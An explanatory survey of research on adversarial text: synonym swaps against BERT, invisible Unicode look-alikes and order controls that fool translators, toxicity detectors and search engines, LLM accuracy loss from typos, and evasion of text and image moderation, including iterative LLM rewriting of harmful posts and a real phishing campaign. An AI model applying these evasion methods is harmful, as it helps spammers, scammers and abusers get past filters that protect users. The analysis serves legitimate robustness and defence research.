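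The limit on which words count as synonyms accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the success rate rose to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the task. Without the grammar check, it never exceeded 15.4%. But a limit strict enough to rule out replacing "ride" with "motorbike" probably also rules out many substitutions that readers would accept, so 5% to 15% may underestimate what a careful human editor could achieve. Morris and colleagues also left open how accurate BERT would be on whole-sentence paraphrases that preserve the meaning. Some of the edits that passed clearly left the meaning intact. One review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

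Lenient checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the older synonym attack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both, the older attack did slightly better, although it needed more than 40 times as many queries. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, also found that most text attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

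How strict the checks should be depends on what the attacker needs. Morris and colleagues point out that someone distributing pirated PDFs only has to keep the content intelligible, while someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker also needs correct grammar.

### Misspelled spam

There is little dispute about whether misspellings change a text's meaning, because readers correct them easily. Misspellings also break words into different tokens, but that alone may not get a message past a filter.

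In 2026, Hummel and colleagues failed to fool a spam classifier with mild edits. They had trained the classifier, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, on 4,459 text messages. It labelled 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly, missing 5 of the 71 spam messages. The edits exposed one spam message that the classifier had originally missed, because the swapped characters raised its spam probability from near zero to nearly one. When the researchers added a step that cleaned up the text first, the probability stayed near zero and the classifier missed the message again.

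The classifier probably resisted the edits because spammers have used odd spellings for years, which makes such spellings a sign of spam. Nothing similar would lead an image network to associate a faint pixel pattern with an attack. But the test covered only a handful of messages, with edits fixed in advance, so it is weak evidence that DistilBERT would resist an attacker who could try messages on it.

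### Characters that readers cannot see

Invisible edits avoid both problems, because the text looks the same to a reader and so keeps its meaning. They are possible because computers store text as a series of numbered characters, and many different series look alike on the screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues used four kinds of alteration:

- characters with no width
- look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a"
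- control characters that make the screen show text in a different order from the stored one
- control characters that delete a letter from the screen but not from the stored text

For each sentence, a program started with random placements, combined the ones that changed the model's output most, and repeated this for several rounds.

Replacing one letter in "paypal" with a look-alike made Google Translate produce the Russian word for "father". Characters that control text order made a translator turn "Send money to account 1234" into a French instruction to send it to account 4321. Altering "You are a coward and a fool" lowered a toxicity detector's rating from 96.8% toxic to 8.2%.

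The sentence about the father shows how damage builds up. Boucher and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. An exact match scores 100, but a good translation with different wording can score much lower.

| Invisible characters | BLEU | The French output, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
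| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the line for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think the worry about my body fat worries him or her |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another person's soul |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "And", over and over |

The single character in the second row split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end". The scores come from one sentence chosen as an illustration, so they are not average losses. From all their tests, Boucher and colleagues conclude that one alteration can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three are enough to make most models useless.

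The study tested eight models on five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, finding names in a text, and recognising emotions. Five of the models were open, and three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's Azure translator and Google's Perspective API, which websites use to detect toxic comments. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of alteration.

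Up to five alterations cut the performance of IBM's open toxicity detector by up to 75%. On the sentence-comparison task, the researchers got the label they wanted from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, up to 80.0% of the time. They aimed for each of the three possible labels in turn, including the correct one, so they would have succeeded about a third of the time without changing anything. Hiding the model's confidence scores lowered the maximum success rate only slightly, to 79.6%.

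The highest attack success rate, 90.2%, was for finding names, but an attack on that task counted as successful if any piece of the text received the chosen label. Alterations that split words create more pieces, which gives the attack more chances to succeed. For classifying emotions, with six possible labels, the highest rate was 79.2%.

There is less evidence on the commercial services. To limit costs, the team tested only 20 sentences on each translator and 50 on Perspective, and ran the search for fewer rounds on the translators. Sentences altered to disrupt Google Translate also disrupted Microsoft's translator, and vice versa, so an attacker might not need to test on the service they are targeting.

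Zero-width characters had no effect on three of the open models, probably because their tokenisers discard them. This supports the view that much of the weakness comes from how a system prepares text rather than from what the network has learned. The deletion trick is less practical than the others because most programs don't copy deleted letters to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to submit the stored text directly.

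Criminals were using invisible characters before researchers studied them as attacks on language models. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, describe a 2018 phishing method in which attackers put invisible characters inside malicious links to get them past Microsoft's checks in Office 365. Also in 2018, the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed invisible characters found in extortion emails.

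### Google and Bing search

Search engines compare the stored characters of a query with those of indexed pages, so the same alterations can keep a page and a query from matching. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) put a copy of the Simple English Wikipedia online, with an unaltered version of its articles and versions altered in seven ways. They tested Google and Bing with 100 articles. Google still hadn't indexed all the pages after a year.

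In the main test, the team searched for each article by its normal title among the pages altered in one way. A page counted as hidden if it was missing from the first page of results. In another test, they altered 100 ordinary questions at random places, searched the whole web, and measured how many of the usual first-page results disappeared. The table gives increases over unaltered text in percentage points, with a range where the team tried several characters of the same kind.

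| Alteration | Pages hidden, Google | Pages hidden, Bing | Usual results lost with nine alterations, Google | Usual results lost with nine alterations, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-width characters | 1 to 100 | 98 | 2 to 68 | 61 to 87 |
| Look-alikes | 100 | 98 | 77 | 88 |
| Order controls | 100 | 77 | 99 | 98 |
| Deletions | 96 to 100 | 58 to 69 | 66 | 90 |

Google handled two of the three zero-width characters well, while Bing seemed to have little or no protection against any of the alterations. The hiding rates come from pages altered throughout, so they don't show how well a few well-placed characters would hide a page, but someone who controls a page can alter all of it. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues had suggested that a dishonest company might do this to its financial filings so that analysts' search tools would miss the bad news.

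Manipulating what other people find is harder, because their search has to contain the altered text. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues imagine someone who promotes an unproven drug on social media and hides the same alteration in the drug's name in the post and on several fake websites. People who copy the name from the post into a search engine find mostly the fake sites, but those who type it get the normal results.

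Grammarly's plagiarism checker also flagged none of the 50 altered quotations the team tried. They don't report how many it flagged without the alterations, so some of the misses may not be due to the attack. Look-alike characters and characters that control text order also changed nearly all the sources that the Bing and Google chatbots of the time cited.

*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024), a thesis submitted in December 2023, reports that the companies had changed virtually nothing in the two years since Boucher's team warned them about the attacks on language models, except that Google Translate now resisted look-alikes and no-width characters, but not order controls. Google's search engine had apparently improved as well. In 2021, adding 250 copies of one no-width character to the query "The meaning of life" had reduced the number of results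 from about 990 million to zero, but in the 2023 study that character had almost no effect on Google.

These checks are three years old, so they don't show how well the services handle such edits today. Boucher offers several reasons for the slow response. Retraining a large model takes time and money, and people disagree about whether such failures count as security flaws. Security and language-model teams may each expect the other to fix the problem, even within a single company.

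## Large language models and small changes to the prompt

Developers now use general language models for many jobs that once needed a specially trained classifier or translator. These models take their instructions and input together as one text, called a prompt. People type prompts carelessly, hitting neighbouring keys, leaving out accents and pasting in stray line breaks. Much of the research on small changes to prompts is therefore about accidents, and measures how much accuracy a model loses when the question stays the same and only its surface changes. An attacker making the same kinds of edit could reduce accuracy by at least as much.

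### Fifteen edits to the same exam questions

Brittlebench covers an unusually wide range of such changes. In its October 2026 revision, Romanou and colleagues apply 15 edits, which fall into four groups:

- word-level edits, such as typos, split or merged words, runs of extra spaces, and the removal of common words like "of"
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
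- augmentation, which adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote by changing the vocabulary, the sentence structure or anything it liked

By default, the word-level edits give each word a 50% chance of a typo but leave equations intact. Nearly all the altered questions passed the meaning check described earlier, and the few failures came from damage to essential phrases such as "greater than". Few people misspell half of their words, so the results apply to very untidy prompts.

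The main test uses six multiple-choice exams on general knowledge, school science, common misconceptions, mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the unaltered exams and how many percentage points it lost under the most damaging edit in each group.

| Model | Unaltered | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
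| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

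Each figure comes from the worst of three or six edits, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Averaged over all six word-level edits, the loss was 3.2 points for Claude, 5.5 for GPT-5 and 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos were the most damaging edit for GPT-5, but Claude lost more to runs of extra spaces (6.5 points) than to typos (4.3). The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may not be real, since the losses varied a lot from exam to exam. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

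The largest loss in the table comes from quotation marks, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option exam. The scoring only counted letters that the model put inside a marker, so the quotation marks may have disrupted the form of the answers as much as their content. Romanou and colleagues highlight this drop of about 21% in their summary, but no other model in the table had a drop close to that size.

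Paraphrasing lowered scores only slightly, except for GPT-5, and it slightly raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may use more standard wording than the original and so be easier for a model to process.

Models can lose much more accuracy on tasks without answer options. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the damaged spacing from the prompt into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs then didn't run. The logic was often still right, so this failure is different from misunderstanding the question.

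### How consistently a model answers

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model gets the same questions right each time. Two models could both score 80% under every wording, one by always succeeding on the same questions and the other by succeeding on a different 80% each time. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases with a standard identity. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the wording. Then

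Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The term Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) measures how much questions differ in difficulty for the model, averaged over wordings. The term E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] measures how much correctness varies across wordings of the same question. Brittleness is the share of the total variance that comes from changes in wording.

For example, take a model that is right 75% of the time and has a brittleness of 25%. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and wording accounts for a quarter of that, or about 0.047. A question that the model gets right under a fraction p of wordings contributes p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always or never gets it right and 0.25 if it gets it right half the time. If the model gets each unstable question right under half of the wordings, these questions make up 0.047 ÷ 0.25, or about 19% of the exam. The model then gets about 66% of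 the questions right under every wording, 9 points less than its average accuracy. At a brittleness of 50%, it would get 56% right under every wording.

Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than roughly a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits for this set of edits. Some models give different answers even to an identical prompt, and because the researchers ran each question only once per wording, their method counts that variation as sensitivity to wording. Harsher edits would raise the figures.

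Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, and GPQA, the graduate-level science exam. Difficulty mattered more than wording on the other four exams. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, so a lead of a point or two on an unaltered exam is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

### What ordinary typing errors cost

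Other studies used far fewer typos and reached very different estimates. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed 10% of the words, either replacing one character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions covering reading comprehension, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school mathematics.

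| Model | Unaltered | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Adding filler words such as "um" barely affected accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with fillers, but to 56.9% with swapped letters. The damage to words, rather than the length of the prompt, therefore causes the loss, and Zhu and colleagues attribute much of it to the unfamiliar tokens that the damage produces.

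The mathematics results overstate the weakness, because some typos change numbers. If swapping two digits turns 48 apples into 84, a person who solved the altered problem correctly would also be marked wrong. In a sample of mathematics problems that four open models had originally solved, the answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap changed a number and 33% of the time when it didn't.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by leaving all numbers unchanged, including those written as words. Their program imitates typing on the keyboards of 12 languages. It alters long words more often than short ones and swaps two letters only if different hands normally type them. On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 of 15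 sentences with errors not based on the keyboard.

Realistic typos did less damage than random ones. With typos in 10% of the words, Gemma 3 4B solved 53.8% of mathematics problems when the errors followed the keyboard layout and 46.9% when they did not. With errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, it solved 53.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle common mistakes better because those mistakes appear in their training text. Tests that scatter random characters probably exaggerate the effect of careless typing.

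The loss also depends on the language. At the same typo rate, Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but gained 2.0% in English. The gain is presumably chance, so differences of a couple of per cent in this test mean little. Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Tests in English alone therefore understate the loss for many users. Zhu and colleagues report an even larger drop in Chinese, from 94% to 64%, but they replaced characters with ones that have neighbouring computer codes. Most people type Chinese by sound, so these replacements don't resemble typing errors.

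The smallest losses come from a French benchmark. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos, but left numbers and other essential terms unchanged. At the higher of two edit levels, removing apostrophes changed about 5% of the words, and each of the other edits changed about 10%. Six open models lost between 0.6 and 1.8 points on average, and the loss was statistically significant for only two of them. Keyboard typos alone lowered scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Most answers that changed from right to wrong were ones where the model had only narrowly preferred the correct option before the edit.

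Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap between these results and those of Brittlebench. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed answers, so a model could not lose marks for replying in the wrong form, as it could in Brittlebench. When Romanou and colleagues reanalysed Claude's answers and left out questions where they could not extract a reply, three of the most damaging word-level edits lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points. In the main results, the same three edits lowered it by an average of 5.1 points, though the two analyses also seem to weight the exams differently.

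Brittlebench's mathematics scores also suggest a problem with the set-up. Llama 3.3 70B solved only 53.8% of unaltered school mathematics problems there, while Zhu and colleagues measured at least 92% for the same model on samples of 100 problems from the same collection. Something other than the edits, perhaps the way the software read the answers, was already lowering the model's score substantially. Formatting errors still matter in products where another program must read the output, but they are weak evidence of whether the model understood the question.

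Short commands give a model less context to guess a damaged word from. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested this on requests to a voice assistant, which average about seven words. The model must assign each request to one of 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. Of 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, 28 were accurate enough for a useful comparison. Typos lowered the accuracy of these 28 models by 1.3 to 25.9 points, while swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average.

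None of the 28 models lost any accuracy when the text was put in lower case. Such a uniform result is suspicious, and the requests may have had no capitals to remove. The 25.9-point loss is also hard to interpret because it comes from a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the test allowed only 20 tokens of output. A smaller model of the same type scored zero on unaltered requests because its reasoning used all 20 tokens.

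The other differences between models are harder to explain away. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on unaltered requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points, nine times the drop for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so another set might narrow the gap. A developer choosing a model for typed commands should still test it on misspelled ones, because accuracy on correctly spelled text doesn't reliably predict accuracy on text with typos.

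### Larger models lose less

Within most model families, larger models lose less of their score. The table gives the share of the original score that each model lost, with its number of parameters in billions (B). The figures from Romanou and colleagues are for the most damaging word-level edit, and those from Yu and colleagues are for the higher edit level.

| Study | Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
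|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 9.9% (1B) | 5.7% (4B) | 3.7% (12B) |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1B) | 7.9% (7B) | 4.3% (13B) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7B) | 8.2% (4B) | 5.7% (8B) |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 2.1% (4B) | 1.5% (12B) | 0.8% (27B) |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3 | 2.4% (8B) | 1.7% (14B) | 0.8% (32B) |
| Romanou and colleagues | Qwen3 | 12.2% (4B) | 10.8% (8B) | 9.2% (32B) |
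| Romanou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 21.7% (8B) | | 10.9% (70B) |

The largest model lost the smallest share in six of the seven rows and tied with the smallest model in the other. The loss shrank with scale, by about half between the two Llama models, but it did not disappear. Romanou and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that scale solves the problem, which is fair if "solves" means eliminating the loss. The effect of padding varied less regularly with size, and Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as many points to it as the 4B version did.

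The commercial models don't clearly continue the trend. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 8.3% of its score and GPT-5 lost 12.6%, with Qwen3 32B between them. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of scale, because the makers of the commercial models have not published their sizes and GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning.

All the commercial models in these studies now have successors. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which Jia and colleagues attacked with altered pictures in August 2026, are newer than Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024. The trend with size gives some reason to expect smaller losses from newer models, but none of these five studies tested those models.

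### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning through a question could in principle help a model detect and correct a misspelled word. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning before answering, which the prompt in their main test allowed but didn't insist on. Without the request for reasoning, three damaging word-level edits lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.4 points.

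This small benefit almost disappears when measured by the relative increase in errors. The edits increased Claude's error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. Reasoning reduced errors on both edited and unedited prompts, but by about the same proportion.

The size of a drop in accuracy can be misleading, as in the case of GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues found that it solved 42% of unaltered mathematics problems when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned in writing. Swapping letters in the problems reduced these figures to 40% and 70%. The drop was ten times as large with reasoning, but the model still solved far more of the altered problems that way. The drop was smaller for direct answers because the model had fewer correct answers to lose.

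That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4, which was about equally accurate on unaltered questions with reasoning on or off. With neighbouring-key typos, it scored 75.8% with high reasoning and 81.5% with reasoning off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through many later steps. The evidence is thin, because each score is based on only 400 questions, which makes the 5.7-point gap only about twice its sampling error, and because the direction of the effect varied by task. Reasoning increased the loss from these typos from 6 points to 23 when the model had to choose how a text continues, but reduced it from 16 points to 8 on questions about physical common sense.

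Some of the numbers in the mathematics problems also changed, so a model that reasons carefully from a wrong number will reach an answer that the test marks as wrong. Together, the experiments give no good reason to expect that more reasoning will make a model much less sensitive to typos. Finding out whether it makes a model more sensitive would take a larger test that leaves the numbers unchanged.

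### Edits that someone chooses

None of these studies searched for the change that would do the most harm to a particular question, as TextFooler did with synonyms. But picking the worst of six word-level edits for a whole exam lowered Claude's accuracy twice as much as the average edit did. An attacker who could pick a different edit for each question would lower it further, because each question needs only one wording that fails.

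Attackers can also combine edits. Romanou and colleagues tested pairs of edits on Qwen3 8B with MMLU, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single edit did. Reversing the order of the two edits could change how much accuracy fell. Anyone who read these prompts would easily see that they were damaged.

The location of an edit can matter more than the number of edits. Zhu and colleagues used mathematics problems to which other researchers had added an irrelevant sentence. They swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Across four open models, typos in the needed part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for typos in the irrelevant part, a drop that could be due to chance. The needed part also contains the important numbers, so some of the larger drop may come from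 changes to the problem itself.

This limits what an outsider can do with misspellings. People who type a question usually want the right answer, so an attacker normally has to alter other text that enters the prompt, such as a web page or a product review. The attacker can damage the facts the model needs if they are on that page, but misspelling the page seems to achieve little if those facts are in the user's own question. The experiment did not test sentences written or selected to mislead the model, which an attacker who controls a page could add just as easily.

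## Content moderation and spam filters under evasion

Spammers and some social media users want software to misclassify what they write. When a filter blocks a message, they can change it and try again.

### From upload to decision

A website that uses a commercial moderation service sends it each comment or picture and receives a confidence score for each of several categories, such as hate or sexual content. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, explain that the website, not the provider, chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a violation. The website also chooses the consequence, which can be deletion, an age barrier, a warning label or no longer recommending the post. Some sites give the score to a human moderator as guidance, others ask people to check only posts near the threshold, and a blog with no staff may apply the threshold without human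 review. Jigsaw, the Google offshoot behind the toxicity-scoring service Perspective, discourages full automation because models make mistakes.

Mail filters use more than the text of a message. Microsoft Defender for Office 365, which protects organisations' mail, filters messages in four phases. It first blocks servers and domains with a bad reputation. It then checks whether senders are who they claim to be and whether anyone is imitating a person the recipient knows. In the third phase, machine-learning models analyse the text and links, and the filter opens attachments in an isolated environment to see what they do. After delivery, it checks links again when someone clicks on them, and it can remove messages that turn out to be malicious.

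A missed threat or scam harms its target, while a wrongly blocked post or email harms its author and the people who wanted to read it. Hartmann and colleagues note that both errors can drive people off a platform. Lowering the blocking threshold protects more targets but also blocks more innocent authors, so a miss rate means little without the rate of wrongful blocks.

### Errors on ordinary language

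Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five text-moderation services in 2024. The texts came from four research collections, each half hateful and half harmless. The table gives the results for two of these collections. Civil Comments contains long comments with openly hateful language, and ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements that mostly convey hate without slurs.

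| Service | Open hate missed | Harmless comments flagged | Implicit hate missed | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

OpenAI's 33.2% looks like a misprint, because its published accuracy of 70.3% on the same statements implies that it missed about 54%.

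Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate, partly because of the threshold used. Given one hateful and one harmless statement picked at random, Perspective scores the hateful one higher 82.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for Google's service. With a lower threshold, Perspective would have caught much more hate but also flagged more harmless statements.

Wrongful flags matter more on a real site, where far less than half of the text is hateful. If 1,000 of 100,000 comments were hateful, then at the error rates in the table, Amazon's service, the most accurate on open hate, would catch 919 of them and also flag 7,425 harmless comments. A site that deleted everything flagged would remove about eight harmless comments for every hateful one.

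The harmless texts that the services flagged were often about the groups that moderation should protect, because the services rely heavily on words that name a group. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services made similar errors on slurs that a group has reclaimed and on replies that challenge hate speech.

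These are errors on ordinary variation in language. Nobody had rewritten the texts to get past these five services, so the miss rates don't measure evasion. Hartmann and colleagues also examined a sample of the misses and recorded a likely reason for each. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the reasons, depending on the service, and unusual spellings for 0% to 3%. The collections may have contained few misspelled slurs, so the low share for spelling isn't evidence that the services resist deliberate misspelling.

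### Rewording until a post gets through

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases that scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity on Perspective's demonstration website. Small misspellings and stray punctuation lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. When the researchers negated the original phrases, for example to say that someone was not an idiot, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, far higher than those of the misspelled insults.

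Nine hand-picked phrases are not enough to estimate a success rate, but the weakness persisted. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found no significant improvement at the start of its work on negation, and *Bad Characters* had lowered Perspective's scores with invisible characters in 2021. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and cites falling demand for a separate tool of this kind.

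Platforms are increasingly using general language models as moderators. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social and local-service platforms, including gambling adverts, pornography and abuse. All of the posts had got past the platforms' own moderation before users reported them. Seven leading language models, given the posts without any changes, missed 38.4% of them on average.

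The researchers then had another language model rewrite the posts over 12 rounds. In each round it proposed a new way of rewording a group of similar posts, and it kept the proposal only if more of the group got past the moderator with the harmful meaning still recognisable. The average success rate rose to 80.3%, with most of the increase in the early rounds. The rate against GPT-5.5, which had missed the fewest original posts, rose from 31.7% to 73.1%.

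The test favours the attacker. The posts had already fooled one moderation system, so the 38.4% figure can't be applied to harmful posts in general. The rewriting model also received the moderator's written explanation of each verdict, which a real user wouldn't normally see. The test also included no harmless posts, so a moderator that flagged everything would have got a perfect score.

The automatic check on meaning was also weak. People who reviewed a sample of rewrites that had got past a moderator found that 84% of those counted as successes still conveyed the harmful meaning, as did 77% of those the check had rejected. Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound, but if the shares in the sample hold for the seven leading models, the true rate is between 67% and 82% and could be lower than reported.

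The attack's success depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded 73.0% of the time with a DeepSeek model and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which refused most of the requests or made them harmless. Those refusals and changes offer no protection if the attacker can use the DeepSeek model instead.

Other attacks rely on the difference between how people see text and how models process it as tokens. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) changed the layout and emphasis of text so that people recognised the harmful message more than 86% of the time while moderation systems detected less than 1% of it. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) put harmful text into pictures in forms people can read and reported success rates above 90% against models including GPT-5.

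### Altered pictures and three commercial services

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tried attacks on image moderation that needed no rewriting model and no feedback. They applied seven simple alterations, including blurring, random noise and colour changes, and sent about 600,000 queries to the services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. For the three alterations with no adjustable strength, the table shows how many of 1,000 pornographic pictures each service flagged at first, and what share of those it passed after the alteration.

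| Service | Originals flagged | Greyscale | Colours inverted | Colour channels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 912 | 4.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| Amazon | 962 | 1.8% | 44.0% | 3.1% |
| Google | 985 | 1.1% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Amazon's result for inverted colours stands out, and the scoring rule doesn't explain it, because Alecci and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any warning label. For Google, they counted only the ratings "likely" and "very likely", so a site that also acted on weaker ratings might have caught more of the altered pictures.

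The success rates leave out the pictures that a service passed before they were altered, but these also matter to a website and its users. If they still pass after inversion, 461 of the 1,000 inverted pictures get past Amazon, 162 get past OpenAI and 77 get past Google. More than half of the 162 that get past OpenAI had already passed unaltered.

Alecci and colleagues altered only pictures that were already flagged. This isolates the effect of the alteration, but it counts changes in only one direction. Almost any alteration will shift a picture's score a little, which pushes some flagged pictures below the threshold and some unflagged ones above it. Their rates therefore can't show whether the alterations lower scores in general or just shift them in both directions. An attacker who can try several versions of a picture benefits either way.

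The team sent most of its queries to OpenAI's service because it is free. It is also the only one of the three services that the team tested on other kinds of content.

| Collection | Originals flagged by OpenAI | Greyscale | Colours inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography (LSPD) | 912 of 1,000 | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| Sexual content, violence and self-harm (UnsafeBench) | 704 of 3,010 | 16.3% | 34.7% |
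| Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 13.6% | 21.5% |

The loss from inverted colours was 8% on pornography, about a quarter of the loss on UnsafeBench, so a developer who tested only pornography would have underestimated it. Within UnsafeBench, pictures of self-harm were the easiest to get past the service and violent ones were generally the hardest. One possible reason for these differences is that some kinds of content score closer to the threshold before anyone alters them.

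The 21.5% result for memes is probably a poor measure of how well OpenAI's service recognises hateful memes, though Alecci and colleagues present it as a weakness in content whose meaning depends on words and picture together. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate only in text submitted as text, not in images. The team removed from UnsafeBench the categories that the service doesn't support, but kept the memes. OpenAI presumably flagged those 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence.

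When an alteration's strength was adjustable, the researchers limited the damage using a version of the SSIM similarity score that compares images at several scales. With a minimum score of 0.6 out of 1, random black and white pixels got 45.5% of the flagged pornographic images past Amazon, 31.7% past Google and 30.4% past OpenAI. This limit permits plainly visible damage, and the researchers did not ask viewers what they could still make out. Fewer images got through under stricter limits.

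In another test, with no similarity limit, each type of noise or blur got 86% to 100% of the pictures past OpenAI's filter at some strength. Those figures are of little use, because at full strength the picture may no longer show anything worth blocking. The greyscale results are lower but more worrying, since a greyscale photograph shows almost everything the original did. Inverted colours fall in between, because the shapes remain but the picture looks like a photographic negative, which makes it less useful to anyone who wants to attract an audience.

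### The phishing campaign that split words

In September 2026 Microsoft described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters against mail filters. Its researchers had found the campaign by accident while searching for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants. Security researchers had shown that such instructions could be written in a little-used set of characters that most programs don't display. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

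The messages offered business loans and credit lines and contained no hidden instructions. The sender had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". As in *Bad Characters*, the recipient saw the normal word, but the stored text no longer contained it.

In the first phase of the campaign, the sender sent between 1 million and 2.37 million such messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. The volume peaked on 26 February, had fallen by about 80% by late March, and dropped sharply again after 15 May. Microsoft traced the messages to disposable domains with names built from a small set of financial words. The sender routed the messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform whose good reputation could make them look more like ordinary advertising.

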